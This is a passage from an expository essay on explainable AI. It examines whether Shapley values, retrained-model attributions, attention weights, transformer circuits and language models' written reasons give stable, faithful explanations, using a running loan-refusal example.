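A defender can answer that a feature's average effect is a different quantity from its presence in a sufficient reason, as Camburu and colleagues had already argued. They also give an example where sufficient sets do worse. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" plays no part in the rating for taste. But when the first "amazing" is hidden, their model applies the second to taste, so "Tastes" and the second "amazing" pass the test for a sufficient set. The Shapley value of the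 second "amazing" is only 0.08, compared with 0.42 for the first.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends its definition of relevance, which comes from 1990s work on logical explanation. It argues that considering only the sufficient reasons with the fewest features would not remove the problem with Shapley values, because a feature that occurs in no sufficient reason cannot occur in one of the shortest. This is correct, but it answers only people who already accept sufficient reasons as the standard. Someone who wants to know about average effects has no reason to call the guarantor's score an error. The proof does show that a Shapley ranking should not be read as a ranking of sufficient reasons, and an applicant told her "main reasons" could easily read it that way.

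It is less clear how often the two rankings conflict in practice. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) finds records where an irrelevant feature scores higher than a relevant one, both with exact Shapley values and with SHAP's estimates. The later *Refutation* leaves the question of which kinds of function are affected to future research.

### One score for all the sufficient reasons

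Audemard and colleagues propose scoring a feature value by the share of all sufficient reasons that contain it, which they call its explanatory importance. Low savings and a bad credit history each score 1/2 with the first lender and 1 with the second, so this score can distinguish the two models, whereas Shapley values cannot. It requires no background data. Computing it can be very slow in the worst case, but in 87 of 90 datasets it finished within 100 seconds for every case they tried.

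But the score still leaves out how the features combine. In the paper's example, a tree recognises a type of orchid from four features, and its decision about one flower has two sufficient reasons: features 1 and 4, or features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 4 scores 1 and the others score 1/2. A tree whose sufficient reasons were features 2 and 4, or features 1, 3 and 4, would produce the same scores.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) looks for one set of features instead of scoring each separately. It measures two distances for a set S. One is how far the average prediction with only S known is from the full prediction, which is small if S is sufficient. The other is how far the prediction without S is from the base value, which is small if S is necessary. The method minimises

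α × (first distance) + (1 − α) × (second distance)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. For the first lender, savings alone have distances of 0 and 0.90, so they are sufficient but not necessary. For the second lender the distances are 0.90 and 0, so they are necessary but not sufficient. Savings and credit history together have distances of 0 and 0 with both lenders. A search that may choose two features will therefore return the same pair for both, and the applicant will again not know whether she has to fix one problem or two.

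## Can models that give the same answers have different reasons for them?

The earlier model, which we can call model A, gives anyone with missed payments a 0.90 probability of being a bad risk and everyone else 0.10, and it ignores overdrafts. Model B does the same with overdrafts and ignores missed payments. Of 100 past borrowers, 40 had both missed payments and an overdraft, and all of them defaulted. Another 40 had neither, and all of them repaid. Ten had only missed payments and ten had only an overdraft, and half of each group defaulted. Both models are well calibrated, and each classifies 90 of the 100 correctly. No model that uses only these two features could be more accurate.

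Both models give 0.90 for a new applicant with both marks. With these borrowers as background data, model A's marginal Shapley values are again 0.40 for missed payments and 0 for the overdraft, while model B's are 0 and 0.40. When two runs on the same model rank the features differently, at most one ranking can be correct for a given estimand. Here both rankings are correct, because the values have no sampling error and describe different models. A lender who replaced A with B would still refuse this applicant, but for a different reason.

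### Same labels, different gradients

A and B disagree about 20 of the hundred borrowers, but Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that gradient explanations can differ even between models that agree about everyone. For any two-class model that decides by the sign of a score, and any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function g, there is a second model that gives every input the same label as the first. The second model's gradient equals the gradient of g everywhere except in a strip along the decision boundary, and the strip can be as narrow as one likes.

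The proof constructs the second model by changing g. It adds a constant large enough to keep the score above zero where the first model answers yes, and subtracts one large enough to keep it below zero where the first model answers no. A constant does not change the slope, so the new score has the same gradient as g, except in the strip where it climbs from one level to the other.

Suppose the first model refuses anyone with a debt above 5,000. The second model's log-odds of refusal are 4 + g above that limit and −4 + g below it, where g depends only on the applicant's age and stays between −1 and 1. Its predictions are near-certain, with probabilities of refusal above 0.95 or below 0.05. Away from the limit, the gradient for debt is zero, so a gradient explanation would attribute the prediction entirely to age, even though no change in age could reverse a refusal.

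The theorem guarantees that the two models give the same labels, but their confidence scores can differ. It does not show that the gradients of the probability can differ between models that give every possible input the same probability, because such models would be the same function. Sufficient reasons depend only on the labels, so models with the same labels also have the same sufficient reasons. In the example, both models refuse people for the same sufficient reason, a debt above 5,000.

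### Same probabilities, different score gradients

One kind of gradient can change even if every probability stays the same. Many neural networks compute a score z for each class and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same function of the input, c(x), to every class's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged for every possible input, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c(x)), which cancels. But the gradient of each score changes from ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ to ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ + ∂c/∂xᵢ, and c can be any differentiable function.

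For example, scores of 2.75 for "bad risk" and 0 for "good risk" give a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, and so do scores of 102.75 and 100. If the extra 100 comes from adding twice a 50-year-old applicant's age to both scores, the gradient of each score with respect to age rises by 2. That could put age at the top of the list of features, even though age has no more effect on the prediction than before.

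Explaining the probability, or the difference between two classes' scores, avoids this problem because c cancels in both. (With two classes, that difference is the log-odds.) The problem is a good reason not to explain a single class's raw score, but it does not show that attributions in general fail to identify the reasons for a decision.

### Retraining the same kind of model

To test whether ordinary training produces models that differ in this way, Black and colleagues trained 500 neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the random seed, and another 500 on each dataset with one training record left out. They then compared the gradients of randomly chosen networks in pairs.

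On German Credit, two networks trained with different seeds shared on average 27% of their five most important features for the same applicant. Explanations of two different applicants by the same network shared 20%. Retraining with a new seed therefore changed an applicant's explanation almost as much as switching to a different applicant. Leaving out one training record changed explanations less, with 49% of the features shared. On Adult, the income dataset, networks with different seeds shared 83%.

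These averages include people the networks labeled differently, so part of the variation comes from models that gave different answers. On German Credit, 57% of applicants got conflicting labels from at least two of the 24 networks in a typical comparison.

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, studied SHAP values and controlled the comparison more tightly. They used the same sampled sets of features and the same 100 background records for every model. Two models that computed the same function would therefore have received identical explanations, so none of the differences they report come from random variation between runs of SHAP.

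They trained 1,224 models on each of three datasets, varying the settings, the seed and the type of model (logistic regression and two kinds of neural network). They compared the 36 best models with one another, and separately compared 100 models that shared the best configuration and differed only in their seeds. The table shows how often two models' explanations of the same person differed, averaged over 1,000 people. Two top-3 sets count as different if they contain different features or if a shared feature has a different sign.

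| Dataset | Top-3 set differs, new seed only | Top-3 set differs, 36 best models | A top-3 feature reverses sign, new seed only | A top-3 feature reverses sign, 36 best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Safe Driver | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

The sign reversals are more troubling for an applicant. She could learn from one model that her existing credit lines hurt her application and from another, equally good one that they helped. A linear model shows how this can happen. If two features nearly always have the same value, the model's predictions depend almost entirely on the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0.6 and −0.2 all give about the same predictions, but the second feature's weight is positive in the second pair and negative in the third. Brunet and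 colleagues prove for a class of linear models that correlation between features widens the range of weights that fit the data about equally well.

Models that agree on a person's probability do not reliably agree on the explanation. Brunet and colleagues also compared the two kinds of agreement and found practically no relationship on UCI Credit Card and Safe Driver. On Give Me Some Credit they found a weak to moderate one, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.58 depending on the set-up, so explanations agreed less where predictions agreed less. Shaikhina and colleagues had found that Shapley values on Adult varied much more where models disagreed, but they measured the variance of the scores, whereas Brunet and colleagues compared the leading features.

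### Do the explanations fall into groups?

The studies by Black and Brunet appeared at peer-reviewed conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, in 2022. Three more recent studies are preprints with no stated venue. Two have a single author and the third is by three independent researchers. Several groups have found, using different methods, that retraining can change explanations, so that finding is well supported. The specific figures in each preprint are supported only by that preprint.

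*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026; first released in 2025) examines whether the explanations from repeated training scatter around one pattern or fall into distinct groups. The method trains many models on the same data, computes a list of SHAP scores for each, and clusters the lists. The lists often formed several clusters on COMPAS and on Breast Cancer, a dataset of tumour measurements, for both logistic regression and random forests. Bensmail interprets the clusters as different mechanisms that the same training procedure can produce.

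For logistic regression, the variation came from changing the settings, because the training algorithm always gives the same result for the same data and settings. Bensmail also tested artificial data with uncorrelated features and a linear rule. The explanations formed one cluster when the regularisation strength (a setting that limits the size of the weights) was fixed, and several when it varied. So correlated features are not the only possible source of the clusters.

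But the clusters may say little about mechanisms. Before clustering, Bensmail subtracts the average list from each list and scales what remains to length one, which makes tiny differences as large as big ones. Suppose four models give two features these scores:

| Model | Missed payments | Low savings | After subtracting the average and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | −0.71, 0.71 |
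| 2 | 0.605 | 0.395 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.385 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.380 | 0.71, −0.71 |

A cluster analysis would find two perfectly separated groups, although all four models rank the features the same way and their scores hardly differ. Bensmail reports that different clusters appear at nearly identical settings, and takes this as evidence that the scores don't vary smoothly with the settings. In the example, scores that vary smoothly would produce the same result, since models 2 and 3 could have nearly identical settings. The clusters in the real data may still reflect large differences, but checking this would require the unscaled scores.

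### Models of different types

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tests whether the choice between a tree-based model and logistic regression matters when both give the same answer, such as refusing a loan applicant. It uses four tree-based models and logistic regression on 24 datasets. The comparison covers only cases that all five models put in the same class, about 68% of the test data on average, though the models could still give those cases different probabilities.

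Across 93,510 comparisons, the average rank correlation between two models' SHAP values was 0.68 when both models were tree-based and 0.42 when one was tree-based and the other was logistic regression. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models had different sets of top three features, and in 8.0% the sets had no features in common. On COMPAS, for defendants whom both models classed as high-risk, the leading feature was prior convictions with XGBoost, a tree-based model, and age with logistic regression.

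Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement. The strongest evidence is an experiment on 20 datasets with fixed training and test data. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. But a correlation of exactly 1.000 may only mean that the seed had no effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads report in *The Attribution Impossibility*, another of the 2026 preprints, that XGBoost trains identical models from every seed unless it samples rows or columns at random. If the default settings in Thackshanaramana's experiment included no such sampling, the two XGBoost models in each comparison were identical.

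The neural networks also fit the conclusion poorly. Two of them had an average correlation of 0.55, barely higher than the 0.51 to 0.53 between models of different types. The SHAP values for the tree-based models and logistic regression also came from different estimators. Thackshanaramana found little sampling noise in either, but the two estimators may treat missing features differently. If they do, some of the gap comes from the explanation method.

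The paper includes a proof that the gap persists however much data there is. The proof is hard to accept, because its argument that two tree-based models must end up with the same SHAP values relies mainly on the models making the same predictions. That argument would also apply to a tree-based model and a linear model that made the same predictions, so the gap between them would close too.

A more practical product of the study is an agreement score for individual cases. For k models that give a case the same label, it is the average rank correlation between their lists of SHAP values:

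R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ ρ(φᵢ, φⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of models. Thackshanaramana computed the score from four of the five models and checked it against the fifth. When R was above 0.7, the fifth model's explanation agreed with the others 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when R was below 0.5. The difference is large, but the thresholds came from the same datasets as the test, so the score may do worse on new data. Nor does a high R show that an explanation is faithful. Several models could share an explanation method's mistake, or agree with each other while the lender uses a model that works differently.

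### Correlated features

Caraker and colleagues try to show that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, and want a ranking to have three properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance.
- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model under consideration.
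- It is complete, meaning that it decides the order of every pair. (This has nothing to do with complete reasons.)

If two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both. For models A and B, a complete ranking must put either missed payments or overdrafts first. If it is also stable, it must use the same order for both models, so it will be unfaithful to one of them.

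The researchers checked the proof by computer, but the result is almost a restatement of its premise. They write in an appendix that a constant ranking is "trivially impossible" when models disagree. The substantial claim is that correlated features lead to such opposite rankings in practice, but the features must also be about equally important, as the researchers acknowledge. In data from Lending Club, a lender, they found three correlated pairs of features, one with a correlation of 0.86. None of the pairs was unstable, because one feature in each was clearly more important.

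This combination seems to be common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had an unstable order, which they define as flipping more than 10% of the time. They also simulated a lender with five correlated measures of income and 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants refused, the main reason given would have depended on which model the lender used.

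### Does the model or the explainer vary more?

The same paper compares retraining with rerunning on the Breast Cancer dataset, which has 569 records and 30 features (435 pairs of features). Across 20 neural networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable. To control for sampling noise, the researchers ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one network with different background records. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 background records, and 4% with 200. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places 40% of the time across networks but never across reruns.

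The 87% may overstate the effect of retraining. The experiments generally used a different split into training and test data for each seed, so the cases being explained changed along with the model. For XGBoost, keeping the test data fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%. The researchers do not report the same check for the networks.

Hwang and colleagues generally found the same pattern on their two smaller datasets, which are about the size of Breast Cancer. Rerunning mattered more only on their two larger datasets, so the two studies do not contradict each other. More training data could plausibly make retrained models more alike without stabilizing an explainer that still draws only 100 background records, but neither study isolates the effect of dataset size.

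The studies also rank different things. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of individual predictions, while Caraker and colleagues averaged the absolute SHAP values over many cases before ranking them. Averaging partly cancels sampling errors, which makes reruns look more stable, but it does not remove a difference present in all of a model's predictions. The Breast Cancer dataset also has many nearly duplicate measurements, so retraining can more easily shift importance from one feature to another.

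Brunet and colleagues removed rerun variation altogether, so their results offer a rough check on the finding that the explainer can be the larger source of variation on Give Me Some Credit. On that dataset, retraining alone changed the top-3 set in 35.6% of their comparisons. Rerunning alone changed it in 49% of comparisons for Hwang and colleagues' FT-Transformer, also with 100 background records. These figures fit the finding, although the models and measures differed.

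### What can another model's explanation refute?

Suppose the lender uses model A and tells the applicant with both marks that it refused her because of her missed payments. She then learns that model B, which is just as accurate, would have refused her because of her overdraft. This does not make the lender's statement false, because model A ignores overdrafts whatever B does. To refute the statement, she would need evidence about A, such as a record with missed payments that A accepts. Disagreement between models therefore does not support the argument from conflict.

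Model B does count against a claim about the data. Of the 50 people with missed payments, 45 defaulted, and so did 45 of the 50 with overdrafts. An analyst who saw only A's explanations might wrongly conclude that missed payments predict default and overdrafts do not. Scientists make this kind of claim when they use SHAP values to find out which measurements are associated with a disease, so for them the retraining studies are direct evidence of a problem.

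Claims about the lender's procedure can also be wrong. Suppose the lender retrains every month and chance determines whether it gets A or B. It refuses the applicant with both marks every month, but refuses someone with only missed payments only in the months when it has A. Missed payments are sufficient for refusal by A, but under the procedure only both marks together guarantee refusal. If the lender says it generally refuses people like her because of their missed payments, that is wrong, even if it is true of this month's model.

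Black's and Caraker's groups both propose averaging attributions over several models to make them more stable. For A and B, the average is 0.20 for each feature. This average is a reasonable answer to a question about the procedure, but it is unfaithful to A, which gives the overdraft no weight. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging only the explanations and leaving the deployed model unchanged, so a lender who deployed A and followed their advice could cite an overdraft that played no part in the decision.

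Black and colleagues avoid this mismatch by using the group of models to make the decision as well. Their selective ensemble answers only when a statistically significant majority of its models agree. In a two-class problem, at least nine of ten models must agree at the usual 5% threshold. In their tests, no two selective ensembles gave conflicting answers, but those with ten models gave no answer for 4.3% of people on Adult and 29.1% on German Credit.

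## Do a model's internal components or its own written reasons give a stabler answer?

Someone with full access to a model can record its internal activity exactly, which avoids some of the sampling noise found in SHAP scores. But they still have to choose which components to examine and how finely to describe them, and different choices can give different explanations. Reading a language model's written reasons doesn't require this access, but the reasons can change from one sample to the next and may have had no effect on the answer.

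### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers had a similar dispute in 2019 about text classifiers that use attention. Such a classifier turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. It then gives each hidden state a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and predicts from the weighted average. Many researchers displayed the weights as a heatmap over the text and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

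Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against this practice roughly as follows:

1. If the attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction.
2. Very different weights often produce almost the same prediction.
3. So attention weights often fail to explain predictions.

To test the second step, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. The model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, so it was nearly certain to be negative according to the model. The original weights emphasised "waste", from "what a waste of time", and the alternative weights emphasised "was". The prediction was still 0.01 with the alternative weights, and random shuffles changed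 it by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction.

The arithmetic of these classifiers shows how this can happen. Their last step is

prediction = σ(Σ αₜsₜ)

where αₜ is the weight on word t, sₜ is the log-odds that its hidden state would produce alone, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose a review has three words with scores of −4.4, −4.6 and −4.8. Any weights will then give a probability between 0.008 and 0.012.

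Hidden states can have such similar scores because the network reads the whole text before it assigns the weights, so the hidden state for "was" may contain information from "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing. In simpler classifiers, where each hidden state depends only on its own word, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.48 to 0.84, depending on the dataset and class, compared with 0.08 to 0.47 in the networks that read words in sequence.

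The 0.01 limit also allows larger changes in log-odds when a prediction is nearly certain. A prediction of 0.50 can move by only about 0.04 in log-odds, while a prediction of 0.01 can rise by 0.70 or fall by any amount. Other things being equal, alternative weights should therefore be easier to find for near-certain predictions. Jain and Wallace did not test this, because they grouped their results by predicted class and largest attention weight, not by confidence. Their main result also had exceptions. When a model predicted from a patient's hospital notes that the patient had diabetes, changing the weights often changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words were decisive.

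Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding another does not make the first false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights.

They therefore trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one such model's predictions differed from the original's by an average of only 0.014, while the average distance between the two models' weights was 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.693. Alternative models therefore exist, but their weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. For a review that all the models rated positive with a score above 0.998, Jain and Wallace's method had moved all the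 weight to one word, while the trained alternative spread it over several.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a simpler classifier that looked at each word separately. On the film reviews, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights contained useful information about the words. The alternative weights also did worse on two of the other three datasets, but did as well on the third, which concerned anaemia. This test shows that the weights can help another model, but it doesn't show that they were the reasons for the first model's prediction.

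Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter about the first premise of the argument from conflict, that two explanations cannot conflict if both identify the reasons for one decision. Jain and Wallace need something like this premise to say that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible. They concede that there may be several plausible explanations, but would then want the model to highlight them all, which is close to asking for the complete reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that different explanations need not exclude each other.

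Their objection about trained models concerns the second premise, that explanations conflict even when the model, input and method stay the same. The weights in these classifiers do not change between reruns. The alternative weights come from an experimenter or from a different model, which may have different reasons for its decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that an explanation can be true even if alternatives exist. But Jain and Wallace still have a good case against reading a heatmap as a list of words the prediction needed. If almost any weights would have given a prediction of 0.01, the particular weights made little difference. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) drew a more moderate conclusion from similar experiments. They found that attention is a noisy guide to importance, and that gradient-based rankings sometimes better predict the effect of removing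 a weight.

The dispute continues, but its focus has shifted. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the evidence came from simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have many. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a move from looking at attention patterns to changing the components that produce them and measuring the effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. Some applied researchers still use attention as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends this use for legal cases and tests whether removing the most heavily weighted sentences changes the predictions.

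### How researchers find a circuit

A circuit is a part of a network that is thought to carry out a particular task. In a transformer, a circuit's components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and blocks that process each word's information separately. A connection between two components means that one uses the other's output.

The main technique for finding circuits is activation patching. It requires two prompts, such as "The book on the table", which takes a singular verb, and "The books on the table", which takes a plural one. The experimenter runs the model on both and records its internal activity. They then rerun the model on one of the prompts, replacing a single component's activity with its activity from the other prompt. If the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changes, that component matters for the task.

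An automated method called ACDC applies the same idea to connections, testing them one at a time and removing each one whose replacement changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Because this is slow, newer methods estimate the effects from gradients. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists the choices a researcher must make first: a behaviour to explain, a set of prompts, and a way of measuring success. The altered prompt serves much the same purpose as the background data in SHAP, since it determines what the model's behaviour is compared with.

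### Does one behaviour determine one circuit?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

They then asked what the neurons in each circuit were computing. A network can compute XOR as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both give the same result through different intermediate steps. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 interpretations that were consistent with its neurons' activity.

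The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched their steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activity in the network. Both algorithms met this requirement, with 159 matches between them. Across many trained networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer, up to about four tasks.

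The 85 circuits are weaker evidence of conflict than they appear. Each is sufficient for the behaviour, and a network can contain several sufficient parts, just as one refusal can have several sufficient reasons. The search also did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may be copies of others with unnecessary connections added. The competing interpretations are more troubling because they assign different calculations to the same neurons.

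Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations of a model may be acceptable if each lets us predict and control it. They compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions but describe the world differently. For those who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, such as accounting for every state of the network and justifying whatever the explanation leaves out. Simplicity alone did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

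### Do circuits stay the same when the data change?

Nobody can list every circuit in larger models, but researchers can repeat the search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. They resampled each set of prompts 100 times and compared the resulting circuits. On average, two circuits shared 56.1% of the connections that appeared in either one.

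The choice of method could matter even more. For a task about comparing years, two sets of options produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections in the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet their outputs differed from the full model's about equally often, on 19% and 20% of the prompts.

Some of this variation comes from poor estimates. The circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average, so many of them were poor explanations. Gradient approximations also add noise. But when the researchers calculated the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, a connection's effect still varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. The exact effect is fixed for any one prompt and one altered version of it, but circuits summarise many prompts, and the same connection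 matters more for some than for others.

The researchers distinguish unstable estimates from a behaviour that has no unique circuit. More data may fix the first problem but not the second. As a provisional standard, they suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

Two studies from June 2026 disagree about what the remaining differences mean. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a better way of scoring connections made circuits at least as stable when the prompts were resampled. But changing the wording of a task could still produce a different circuit. When GPT-2 small chose between singular and plural verbs, its circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. In one test, a circuit that was supposed to encourage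 plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs in another. The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to find one complete circuit for a task that people can express in countless ways.

Wu and colleagues also found that one kind of variation is mostly harmless. Many of the worst circuit scores for individual prompts came from cases where the full model's response was small. Researchers often score a circuit by dividing its error by the size of that response, so the same error gives a worse score when the response is smaller. An error of 0.04 gives a score of 0.08 if the full response is 0.50, but a score of 4 if it is 0.01.

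Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that different circuits often do the same work. They studied a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and must predict D. They varied how common the words were and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), circuits for words of different frequency overlapped by 0.366 on average. Circuits for words of the same frequency overlapped by only 0.385, so most of the difference between circuits came from repeating the ACDC search on new samples.

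The researchers then tested each circuit on the other groups of words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one group helped almost as much with the other groups. To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small models to use one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models that used different components for the two rules, the tests detected the difference.

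The circuits are not completely interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rare words, while circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. Their result still undermines the inference that different circuits mean different mechanisms. By their standard, the low overlap that Wu and colleagues found is not enough to show that the mechanisms differ. The circuit with the reversed effect is better evidence because it failed when applied to a new sentence.

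### The level of description

A description of the main mechanism behind copying is much more stable than a list of individual connections, which changes from one search to the next. In this mechanism, one kind of attention head records which word came before each word, and another uses this to find where the current word appeared earlier and copy what followed. Between 85% and 100% of the mechanism's connections appeared in the circuits for every group of words.

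The level of description also affects tests of whether a circuit is faithful. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection from the selected components, while others keep only the selected connections. The first test is looser, and in the copying experiments it raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Circuits are also only one way to describe a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions researchers in the 1990s who described a recurrent network as a machine that moves between a small number of states.

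Researchers with access to a model's internals still have to choose what to explain, and much of that choice lies in which components, altered prompts and level of detail they use. Access also makes new tests possible, because researchers can check whether a proposed mechanism still works on new inputs. But a circuit that explains how a model usually handles a task may not explain why it reached one particular decision.

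### Written reasons

Language models can also state their reasons in words. These explanations usually vary from run to run because the model samples each word from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. When the temperature is near zero, the model gives almost the same explanation every time, but this consistency shows only that the sampling has been restricted.

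Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, collected several explanations from InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for each question in three arithmetic datasets and two common-sense datasets. They either reworded the question or sampled repeatedly with the same wording. Explanations were more consistent when the answer was correct, and more consistent explanations tended to do better on tests of faithfulness. The models nearly always rated their confidence in their own explanations as high, so these ratings were of little use. The models are several generations old, and current ones may behave differently.

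To compare two pieces of step-by-step reasoning, the researchers count the steps in each that have a match in the other and divide by the total number of steps. In one of their problems, Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven, and the task is to find how many Steven has. One solution might have two steps, stating that Steven has 11 more than Jake and then that 17 + 11 = 28. Another might have three, calling Steven's number S, writing S − 11 = 17, and concluding that S = 28. If only the last steps match, the agreement is 2/5, or 0.4, although the two solutions are mathematically equivalent. Measured variation in reasons therefore depends partly on how finely the reasoning is divided into steps.

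The measure also averages over all the samples, whether or not they give the same answer. Finding out how much reasons vary when a model is nearly certain would require selecting questions on which all or nearly all of its answers agree. Ten identical answers would only roughly indicate near-certainty, because an answer with an 80% probability comes up ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

The researchers also asked models to divide 100 points of importance among the words in a question. In their illustration, "Jake" and "Steven" get 20 points each and "peaches" gets 60, with a stated confidence of 100%. The numbers 17 and 11 get none, even though the answer depends on them and would stay the same if the peaches were apples.

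Their faithfulness test for such explanations might not reveal the mistake. It replaces the supposedly important words with synonyms and checks whether the new explanation gives the synonyms the same ranks. A model could pass by consistently naming words that have no effect on its answer. A better test would change the words and check whether the answer changes.

### When different reasoning counts in favour of an answer

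Self-consistency decoding makes use of variation in a language model's reasoning. It samples several lines of reasoning and chooses the answer that most of them reach. If one solution to the peach problem uses addition and another uses algebra, their agreement on 28 is a reason to trust the answer, as when a person checks a sum by a second method.

Suppose each attempt is right 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. If attempts are independent, two will agree on the right answer 36% of the time and on the same wrong answer 4% of the time. So when two attempts agree, they are right 90% of the time. But attempts by the same model may share mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

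This does not contradict the argument from conflict, because self-consistency is about whether an answer is correct, not why the model gave it. Each sample is also a separate computation, so one may really have used addition and another algebra.

A model's written reasons can affect its answer only if they come before it, because they then become part of the input used to generate the answer. Even then, the answer may not depend on them. Reasons written after the answer may still correctly describe what caused it.

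An experimenter can test this by editing the reasoning. Suppose a language model writes that Alice's savings are too low and then refuses her loan. The experimenter could change that step to say her savings are adequate and let the model continue. If it now approves the loan, the step mattered. If it still refuses, it may have ignored the step or had another sufficient reason to refuse, and this one edit can't show which.

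## What is an explanation supposed to track?

The first lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with low savings or a bad credit history. Suppose an applicant with both receives two letters, one giving her savings as the reason for her refusal and the other her credit history. Whether the letters conflict depends on what she wanted to find out. She might want to know what happened in the computer, what would have got her the loan, why her neighbour did better, roughly how the model works, or whether the lender treated her properly. Each question has its own account of what an explanation should track. The accounts also differ about Alice's two top-3 lists, which are a harder case because they rank features.

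### The process that produced the output

On the simplest view, an explanation should describe what caused the output. A fixed model performs the same calculation every time it receives the same record, so there is only one process to describe.

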